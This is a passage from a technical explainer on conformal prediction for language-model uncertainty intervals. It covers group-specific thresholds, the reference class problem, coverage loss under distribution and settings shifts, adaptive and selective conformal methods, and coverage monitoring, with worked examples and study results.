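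A good starting interval reduces the need for similar cases. If a model's bounds were the correct quantiles for every input, the same cut-off would work for all inputs, and using a larger neighbourhood would add no error. Conrad and colleagues show that when the quantiles are estimates, the error from using a larger neighbourhood is proportional to how far off those estimates are.

### Results with language models

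The most detailed results by subject concern factual claims rather than numerical intervals. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, had models write 300 texts on each of eight subjects. They split each text into separate claims and removed those whose uncertainty was above a threshold. The aim was for everything left to be true in 80% of texts. For Gemma-3 12B, a Google model, the team compared a single threshold with a separate one for each subject and with one that a small network adjusted according to an embedding of the prompt:

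| Subject | Single threshold | Separate thresholds | Adjusted to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 80% | 81% |
| Events | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 81% | 79% |
| Books | 86% | 81% | 81% |
| Inventions | 86% | 79% | 80% |
| Cities | 86% | 81% | 81% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 80% |

The prompt-based method did almost as well as separate thresholds, without being told the subject. It guarantees only average coverage, so its success on individual subjects is an experimental finding. Its results also varied more across data splits than the single threshold's, with a standard deviation for each subject of about 5 to 6.5 points, compared with 3 to 5. Chance variation in the test sets, which had only about 90 texts per subject, would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 4 points.

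The share of claims removed rose from 81% to 89% for artworks and fell from 88% to 83% for inventions. Overall, both methods removed about four in five of the true claims, so a guarantee that holds for every subject may leave little for the user to read.

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, applied the method of Gibbs and colleagues to sets of answers. Llama-3-8B answered each school mathematics problem several times, and the researchers aimed for the set to include a correct answer for 95% of problems. A second model rated the answers, and they also used its ratings to divide the problems into five groups by difficulty. With a single threshold, coverage was 95.1% overall but 79.9% in the worst group. When the threshold varied with difficulty, coverage was 94.8% overall and 88.5% in the worst group.

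The worst group's 88.5% doesn't contradict the theorem, because the features were a smooth function of difficulty rather than the five groups. But two simpler methods did nearly as well. A threshold that varied with difficulty but had no conformal correction also reached 88.5% in the worst group. Keeping only the top answer gave 96.4% overall and 86.5% in the worst group. Most of the improvement on this test therefore came from taking difficulty into account, and little came from the added guarantee.

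### The reference class problem

Suppose a user asks a model what share of adults in Chad smoke. Suppose also that the model's 90% intervals have contained the true value for 95% of 200 health questions but only 80% of 100 questions about poor countries. The user's question belongs to both groups, so either percentage could apply to its interval. Deciding which group's record to apply to a single case is called the reference class problem.

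The two percentages put only loose limits on coverage for health questions about poor countries, which belong to both groups. If there are 20 such questions, they could include anywhere from none to all 10 of the health questions on which the intervals missed, so coverage on them could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

Measuring coverage on a narrower group that contains the question makes the figure more relevant but much less certain. If the intervals contained the true value for 12 of the 20, coverage would be 60%, with a Wilson interval from 39% to 78%. Narrowing the group further increases the uncertainty. The narrowest group contains only the question about Chad, where coverage is either 0% or 100% if the model gives the same interval every time.

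A frequentist can reply that the percentages don't conflict, because each describes a procedure applied to a particular group. Coverage is 95% for health questions and 80% for questions about poor countries. The user should decide which groups matter before looking at the results, and make sure each has enough past cases. Otherwise, a search through many groups can easily turn up one whose coverage looks poor by chance. If coverage is exactly 90% in each of 100 separate groups of 100 questions, there is about a 63% chance that at least one group will show coverage of 82% or less.

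A Bayesian would use all the records as evidence about this one interval. From the two broader groups, someone might expect coverage of about 85% on health questions about poor countries. If they give that expectation as much weight as 20 observed questions, then after 12 hits in 20 they would estimate coverage at (17 + 12)/40, or about 73%. The estimate would be 65% if they gave it the weight of 5 questions, and 81% with the weight of 100.

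The right weight depends on how much coverage varies from group to group. With records for many groups, one can estimate that variation from the data, which is called empirical Bayes. With records for only a few, the weight is largely a matter of opinion. Berger points out that Bayesian methods condition on the data automatically. In the example of the two readings, treating all true values as equally likely beforehand gives 100% and 50%. This works because the example specifies exactly how the errors arise, and nobody has such a description of a language model's errors.

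Software can form the groups, but someone still has to decide what makes two questions similar. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) cluster multiple-choice questions by their embeddings and apply the method of Gibbs and colleagues to the clusters. The groups depend on the embedding model and the number of clusters. Xin and colleagues point out that rewording a question can change the set of answers a conformal method gives. Rewording might also move the question into another cluster and so change its cut-off, even though the right answer is the same.

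A threshold that depends on poorly chosen features can give worse coverage than a single threshold. On trivia questions with a 70% target, Ye and colleagues measured coverage in the worse-covered of two groups. It was 49% with a single threshold, 45% with a threshold that depended on how varied the model's answers were, and 63% with one that used the features they finally chose. The comparison favoured this last threshold because the same features defined the two groups.

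Data can show whether coverage differs between two groups, but not which groups deserve their own coverage guarantee. A hospital might insist on one for patients under 25 because mistakes there would do the most harm, even if this meant collecting more cases or accepting wider intervals. It also has to decide how small a group can have its own guarantee and what counts as a similar patient.

A company that can't settle these choices for its users could show them its record on several kinds of questions. Next to the interval for Chad, it could print how many of its intervals contained the true value for health questions (190 of 200), questions about poor countries (80 of 100) and health questions about poor countries (12 of 20). Someone writing a school report might be content with the interval as it stands, but a health ministry planning a budget would have good reason to look up the figure.

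## Whether coverage lasts when questions, models or uses change

A record such as 190 hits on 200 health questions supports a claim about a model's next answer only if that answer is like the ones in the record. Users may start asking about other subjects, a company may update the model, the world may change, or people may act only on the answers that surprise them. Each of these can break exchangeability, which the conformal guarantee depends on.

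### When users ask different questions

The model whose intervals contained the correct answer for every easy question and half of the hard ones had 90% coverage because only 20% of its questions were hard. If half of the questions become hard, coverage falls to 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%, although the model answers each question exactly as before.

Coverage can fall much further. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five statistical models that predict chronic kidney disease. Each model gave a set of possible labels, with a target of 90% coverage. Coverage ranged from 80% to 98% on patients from the dataset used for calibration, but only from 21% to 25% on patients from a second medical database. That is below the 50% expected from choosing "disease" or "no disease" at random.

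If a company knows how the mix of questions has changed, it can reweight its past cases. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each past case a weight w, which is how common that kind of case is now divided by how common it was in the record. With 80 easy and 20 hard questions in the record and an even mix among users, each easy question gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each hard one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Past case i then counts for a share

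wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new)

of the total, where w_new is the weight of the new question. The cut-off is the smallest score at which the shares of that score and all lower ones add up to 90%. The new question's score is unknown, so its share goes at infinity.

If the new question carries more than 10% of the total weight, the past questions carry less than 90%, so a 90% interval becomes infinite. With 100 past questions, this would happen for a kind of question that is 20 times as common among users as in the record, because its weight would be about 20 out of 120.

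Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of aircraft wing noise. Ordinary conformal intervals had 90.2% coverage on cases like the past ones and 82.2% on a deliberately skewed selection. Reweighting raised coverage on the skewed selection to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between random splits of the data because a few heavily weighted cases largely determined the cut-off. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of equally weighted cases as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). For the 80 easy and 20 hard questions, this is 100²/156.25 = 64.

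Calculating the weights requires a large sample of users' questions but not the answers, and a company with many users will usually have such a sample. The method also assumes that each kind of question is as hard as it was before. If users' hard questions are now harder than the hard questions in the record, no weighting of the old cases will correct for the difference.

### When the model or the prompt changes

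A coverage record applies to one fixed procedure, and companies often change parts of it that users don't see. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and the trained model the same and changed only the temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. They tested eight small open models on four sets of multiple-choice and classification questions, with twelve combinations of settings.

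One test on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, fixed the deployment settings at heavy quantization and a low temperature. Conformal answer sets calibrated with the same settings contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. With cut-offs calculated under the other eleven combinations of quantization and temperature, coverage averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% at worst.

Temperature has this effect because lowering it exaggerates differences between probabilities. With two options, halving the temperature turns 90% and 10% into about 99% and 1%. The score in this test was one minus the probability of the right answer. If the less likely option is right, its score rises from 0.90 to 0.99, which may exceed a cut-off calculated at the old temperature. Intervals built from token probabilities or repeated answers could fail in the same way, because temperature changes both. Bounds that a model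 writes might be less sensitive to temperature, but the study didn't test them.

The size of the effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target, so a company can't correct for the effect with a standard allowance. It can instead calculate a cut-off for every combination of settings it might use and always apply the largest. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this preserves the guarantee under each combination, although the answer sets get larger.

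Calibration can also fail when the prompt changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calibrated a rule for when a model should answer, with a permitted error rate of 10%. The rule still worked when the prompt used formal academic wording, with an error rate of 7.8%, but failed when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Recalibrating on examples with the step-by-step prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, and a few hundred examples were enough.

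*Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that coverage can collapse before accuracy does when developers repeatedly fine-tune a model, so checking accuracy after an update isn't enough. Models trained to report their confidence are much less well calibrated on unfamiliar subjects, so that training doesn't solve the problem either.

### When growth breaks

The world can also change while the questions and the model stay the same. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied quantities that grow faster and faster until something stops them, such as case counts in an epidemic. They asked 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, for the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles of future values. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, then calculated the rank correlation between forecast quality and an index of each model's general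 capability, where a positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

The first test used Freeciv, a strategy game about building an empire. Merrill and colleagues had computer players compete, stopped each game partway, and gave the models a written report on the state of the world. The models forecast six quantities, including each side's treasury and territory. The correlation was +0.67 for the nearest forecast date and −0.42 for the furthest, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.72 to −0.02 for the latter. All four quantities that often fall during a game had negative correlations, though only the treasury's was clearly different from zero on its own. The other two, the number of technologies and the overall score, had positive correlations.

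To find the cause, the team simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public health measure reversed the trend. The models were given 60 steps of the rising phase as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. In a control experiment, the numbers rose in a straight line before a similar drop. More capable models did worse on the epidemics and better on the control, so a drop alone doesn't explain the result.

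| Series (long-range forecasts) | Correlation between capability and forecast quality |
|---|---|
| Strategy games | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Measles in American states, 1928–1962 | −0.41 |
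| Recent influenza seasons in the United States | +0.14 |

The failure was in the upper tail. In the games, the correlation for the 90% quantile fell from +0.78 at the nearest date to −0.57 at the furthest, while the correlation for the 10% quantile barely changed. More capable models detected the growth and extrapolated it further, so their upper quantiles were far above the outcome when the growth stopped. Influenza may not show this effect because it seldom grows explosively enough.

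More capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways, so Merrill and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Larger size and assistant training each made forecasts of simulated epidemics worse. Assistant training made the score at least ten times worse on 41% of the epidemics for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. It never had such a large effect when the data grew in a straight line without a drop.

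The team chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth trends had already broken, so those results can't show how often models fail this way. The measles data are better evidence because they include all 1,339 usable state seasons, mild or severe. But every measles season peaks eventually, and a model given only unlabelled numbers lacked that information.

Telling the models what the numbers measured had mixed effects. Naming the country and start date moved the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but naming the hyperinflations made no difference, even though the models identified the crisis correctly 46 of 48 times when asked directly. When forecasting Brazilian prices for the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the inflation, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

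A test with only yes/no questions would not have shown any of this. On questions such as whether a treasury would exceed its earlier level, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. These questions have a single threshold, so a forecast of ten times the threshold is penalized no more than one slightly above it.

The study scored the forecasts but did not measure how many intervals contained the outcome, and a model can do better on one measure and worse on the other. Suppose 300 people catch a disease, one model's 80% interval is 200 to 100,000, and another's is 400 to 1,000. The first interval contains the outcome but has an interval score of 99,800, where lower is better. The second misses but scores only 600 + 10 × 100 = 1,600. More capable models might therefore have had better coverage than weaker ones despite their worse scores. The gap also depends on the units,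 and it shrinks to 6.2 against 3.8 when the scores are computed on natural logarithms. Even so, a company can't assume that a more capable model will give more useful intervals, and a record from a period of steady growth may not apply once the growth ends.

### Limiting the loss when nobody knows what changed

Reweighting by the mix of questions requires knowing how the mix has changed. If nobody knows, a user can still give recent cases more weight, on the assumption that they are more like the next one. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on how much coverage can be lost. For weights between 0 and 1 chosen in advance,

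lost coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence and its distribution after past case i and the new case trade places. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distribution of case i and that of the new case.

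For example, suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.001 from each case to the next and there are 200 past cases. With equal weights, the limit on the loss of coverage is 2 × 0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 200)/201 = 0.20, so coverage could fall from 90% to as low as 70%. If each case gets 95% of the weight of the one after it, the limit is about 2 × 0.001 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.038, so coverage stays above 86%.

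Discounting old cases also reduces the effective amount of data. With a factor of 0.95, the weighted record is equivalent to about 39 equally weighted cases, however long it is. If the factor is below 0.9, the new case would have more than 10% of the total weight, so a 90% interval would be infinite.

If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the coverage guarantee is not reduced. Barber and colleagues also prove a version in which only changes in the scores weaken the guarantee, so a change in subject does not weaken it if the model's errors follow the same pattern as before. On data about Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% coverage for a long stretch, while the weighted ones stayed close to it.

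The user has to guess the distances, though, because they can't be calculated from the record without further assumptions. After a sudden break such as a new epidemic, all of them may be close to 1, and the formula then guarantees almost nothing.

### Adjusting after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no attempt to describe the change. They adjust the intervals after each outcome. The user keeps a working miss rate a, which normally starts at the target α. If a is 5%, the next interval uses the cut-off that 95% of past scores fall below. Once the outcome is known, the user updates the rate:

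new a = a + γ(α − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it held, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a hit raises the working rate by 0.05 percentage points, which makes the next interval slightly narrower. A miss lowers it by 0.45 points and makes the next interval wider. One miss therefore cancels nine hits.

The rule has a long-run guarantee that needs no assumption about probability. If a falls below zero, the rule gives an infinite interval, which can't miss, so a rises again. If a goes above one, the interval is empty and must miss, so a falls. The working rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the first T updates gives

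a after T answers = a₁ + γ(αT − number of misses),

where a₁ is the starting rate. Since the left side can't leave its narrow range, the number of misses can't move far from αT. Rearranging gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT).

With the values above, the right side is 181/T, or 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 answers. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, gives a tighter limit on excess misses, (α + γ)/(γT), which is 21/T here. So 1,000 answers can include at most 121 misses, even if someone picks the outcomes to make the intervals fail.

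The guarantee holds even if every outcome lands just above the upper bound of each finite interval, but only because the rule starts giving infinite intervals. After 23 misses in a row, the working rate would fall below zero and the next interval would be infinite. From then on, about nine in ten intervals would be infinite, so the rule would be much like the trivial system that gets perfect coverage from useless ranges.

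Gibbs and Candès also tested the rule on less adversarial data. They forecast daily fluctuations in share prices and measured coverage over two-year periods. They present four stocks, chosen from twelve because intervals with a fixed miss rate clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, the fixed method failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive rule's coverage stayed within the range expected by chance. They also replayed the 2020 American presidential election, with about 3,000 counties reporting from east to west. Coverage with a fixed rate dropped sharply when a new time zone began to report, while coverage with the adaptive rule stayed near 90%.

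The guarantee applies only to average coverage over the whole sequence, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the ordinary one. Coverage can be poor for long stretches. Suppose 1,800 intervals in a row contain the outcome, so the working rate climbs from 10% to 100% and the intervals shrink to almost nothing. If conditions then change, more than 200 intervals in a row could miss before the rate returns to zero, yet overall coverage would still be about 89%.

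A larger step size shortens runs of misses but makes the intervals unstable. With a step size of γ = 0.05, the rule allows at most three more misses than the target, but three misses in a row from the starting rate would make the next interval infinite.

The rule also can't adjust until outcomes are known. A shopkeeper learns the day's demand each evening and can update the rate before the next forecast. A health ministry that asks for smoking rates in 50 countries may wait years for new surveys, and by then it will have acted on all 50 answers. Gibbs and Candès list outcomes that arrive late or in large batches as open problems.

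### Acting only on striking answers

Coverage can also fall among the intervals a user acts on, even when the questions, the model and the world stay the same. Suppose house prices in 1,000 towns will each rise by exactly 3% next year. A model gives a 90% interval for every town, and 900 of the intervals contain 3%, while 50 lie entirely below it and 50 entirely above. An investor who buys only in towns where the whole interval is above 3% will pick those last 50 towns, where every interval misses the true value.

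Benjamini, Yekutieli and colleagues (2005), in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters*, showed that confidence intervals lose their coverage when people report only those they select after seeing the data. They proposed to measure the problem with the false coverage rate, the expected share of misses among the selected intervals:

false coverage rate = average of (selected intervals that miss / selected intervals),

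where the fraction counts as zero if nobody selects any. For the investor it is 100%, while the miss rate over all 1,000 towns is 10%.

One remedy is to widen the selected intervals. The simplest way is to multiply α by the share of intervals selected. The investor picked 50 of 1,000 towns, so α becomes 0.1 × 50/1,000 = 0.005, and each of the 50 towns gets a 99.5% interval. If all 1,000 towns had such intervals, about five would miss, half of them on the high side. About 2.5 of the investor's 50 would therefore miss, or 5%, which is below the permitted 10%.

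Bao, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*, prove that this works for conformal intervals if the selection doesn't depend on the calibration cases, but find that the resulting intervals are wider than necessary. They propose applying the same selection rule to those cases and calculating the cut-off only from the ones that pass. For example, an investor who buys where the forecast is above 8% would calibrate on past towns whose forecasts were also above 8%. On real house prices, ordinary 90% intervals contained only 61.5% of the selected prices, while intervals calibrated this way contained 91.4%.

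The guarantee is exact when the selection rule treats past and new cases alike, as a fixed threshold does. A rule that picks the day's ten highest forecasts doesn't, because its threshold depends only on the new cases, so Bao and colleagues adjust the method for rankings. Selection can also raise coverage. In a test on drug properties, *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) found that ordinary conformal sets had coverage below the target on selected drugs when the target was 90%, but one of the two scoring methods gave coverage above it when the target was 20%.

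Few users of a language model follow a written rule for choosing which answers to use. Someone might ask about 30 countries and quote the two most surprising figures in a speech. To calibrate intervals for answers chosen this way, a researcher would need to know what the user finds surprising and have past cases that fit the same description.

### Several answers that must all be right

A budget may depend on ten forecasts, so that one wrong forecast makes the total wrong. If ten 90% intervals hold or fail independently, all ten hold with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Shared causes of error change this probability. It would be 90% if the intervals always held or failed together, and it could be zero if no two ever missed at the same time.

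The Bonferroni correction works however the intervals are related. The user divides α, the permitted chance that at least one interval misses, by the number of intervals, m, and gives each interval a level of 1 − α/m. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, m × α/m = α. With ten forecasts and an α of 10%, each forecast needs a 99% interval, which is 57% wider than a 90% one if the errors are normally distributed. Asking a model for a higher level may hardly change its coverage, so the user would need a conformal correction at 99%, which requires at least 99 past cases.

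*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) offers an alternative for systems in which each stage uses the output of the one before. For each past case, the user calculates a score at every stage and keeps only the largest. The user then sets the cut-off from these largest scores in the usual way. The scores at all stages are within the cut-off exactly when the largest one is, so the ordinary conformal guarantee for the largest score covers every stage.

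The same idea would work for the ten forecasts in a budget. Each past budget would count as one case, and its score would be the largest of its ten forecast errors after each is divided by the width of its interval. If the forecasts tend to fail together, this method needs less widening than Bonferroni. If all ten scaled errors were always equal, the ordinary 90% correction would be enough, while Bonferroni would still require 99% for each interval.

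Kotte's test gives only limited support for the method. It used a three-stage system that finds names in news articles, matches them to database entries and classifies them. At a 90% target, all three stages were within their cut-offs in 86.5% of cases with separate corrections, 93.4% with Bonferroni and 96.4% with the new method, which uses the largest score. At an 80% target, the new method reached only 76.6%, below its guarantee, while Bonferroni reached 88.7%. With 500 test cases, chance could account for the shortfall. More seriously, Kotte calculated the scores from the system's confidence in its own outputs, not from the correct answers. The percentages therefore measure how often new cases passed the cut-off, which may differ from how often all three stages were right.

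### A record that would show whether intervals still hold

A company can check a system's average coverage over many intervals, but that record cannot guarantee coverage for each future interval. Fang proves that without assumptions about how the world may change, no method can keep the chance of a miss below the target for every interval in a sequence, unless the intervals are unbounded. The system gives its interval before the outcome exists, so a sudden change can move the outcome well outside it.

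Before anyone knows the outcome, the company should store each answer's bounds, confidence level and question type, along with the model version, prompt and settings. When the system answers, the company should decide at random whether to check that answer later. It should start a new coverage count whenever the model, prompt or settings change.

The company will want to check the count regularly, but ordinary tests don't account for repeated checks. If it runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate on a new batch of answers every week, a perfectly calibrated system has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a "fundamental trap" and proposes a monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The monitor tracks where each outcome falls within the forecast distribution, so an interval's two bounds aren't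 enough, and it is slow to detect changes that affect only some kinds of case.

A simple calculation shows how this kind of guarantee works. At the kth check, after n outcomes in total, the company allows a margin of

√(ln(k(k + 1)/0.05) / (2n))

below the observed coverage. The permitted chance of error at check k is 0.05/(k(k + 1)), and these chances add up to 5% over all checks, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. With 100 outcomes a month, the margin is 6.2 percentage points after 10 months and 2.5 points after 100 months. Observed coverage of 93% on 10,000 outcomes would then show that the intervals had, on average, at least a 90.5% chance of holding. A system with exactly 90% coverage could never prove that it reaches 90%, so the company must either aim slightly higher or accept a lower figure, such as 87%.

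Fang builds the first option into the adaptive rule. An interval with a 30% chance of missing may still contain the true answer, so the count of misses can understate the true miss rate. Fang's version adds a statistical margin and a buffer to the count before updating the working rate. With high probability, this keeps the true average miss rate below the target at every moment, but it also widens the intervals.

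An average since launch can hide a recent failure. If coverage is 92% for eleven months and 60% in the twelfth, the yearly figure is still 89%. The company should also report coverage over a recent period, although a fixed period such as one month never has enough outcomes to eliminate the margin of error. Some monitors also assume that the scores they track are exchangeable, but *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that these scores can inherit dependence from the forecast errors, which breaks that assumption.

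When true outcomes are scarce, a second model's predictions of them can help detect an unsafe error rate. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) combined known and predicted outcomes in a test on forest types and detected an unsafe error rate much sooner than with the known outcomes alone, while keeping false alarms rare.

The record should also mark which answers people acted on and give coverage for those answers separately. If the investor had bought in 50 out of 1,000 towns, overall coverage would have been 90%, and only a separate count would have shown that the intervals for all 50 missed.
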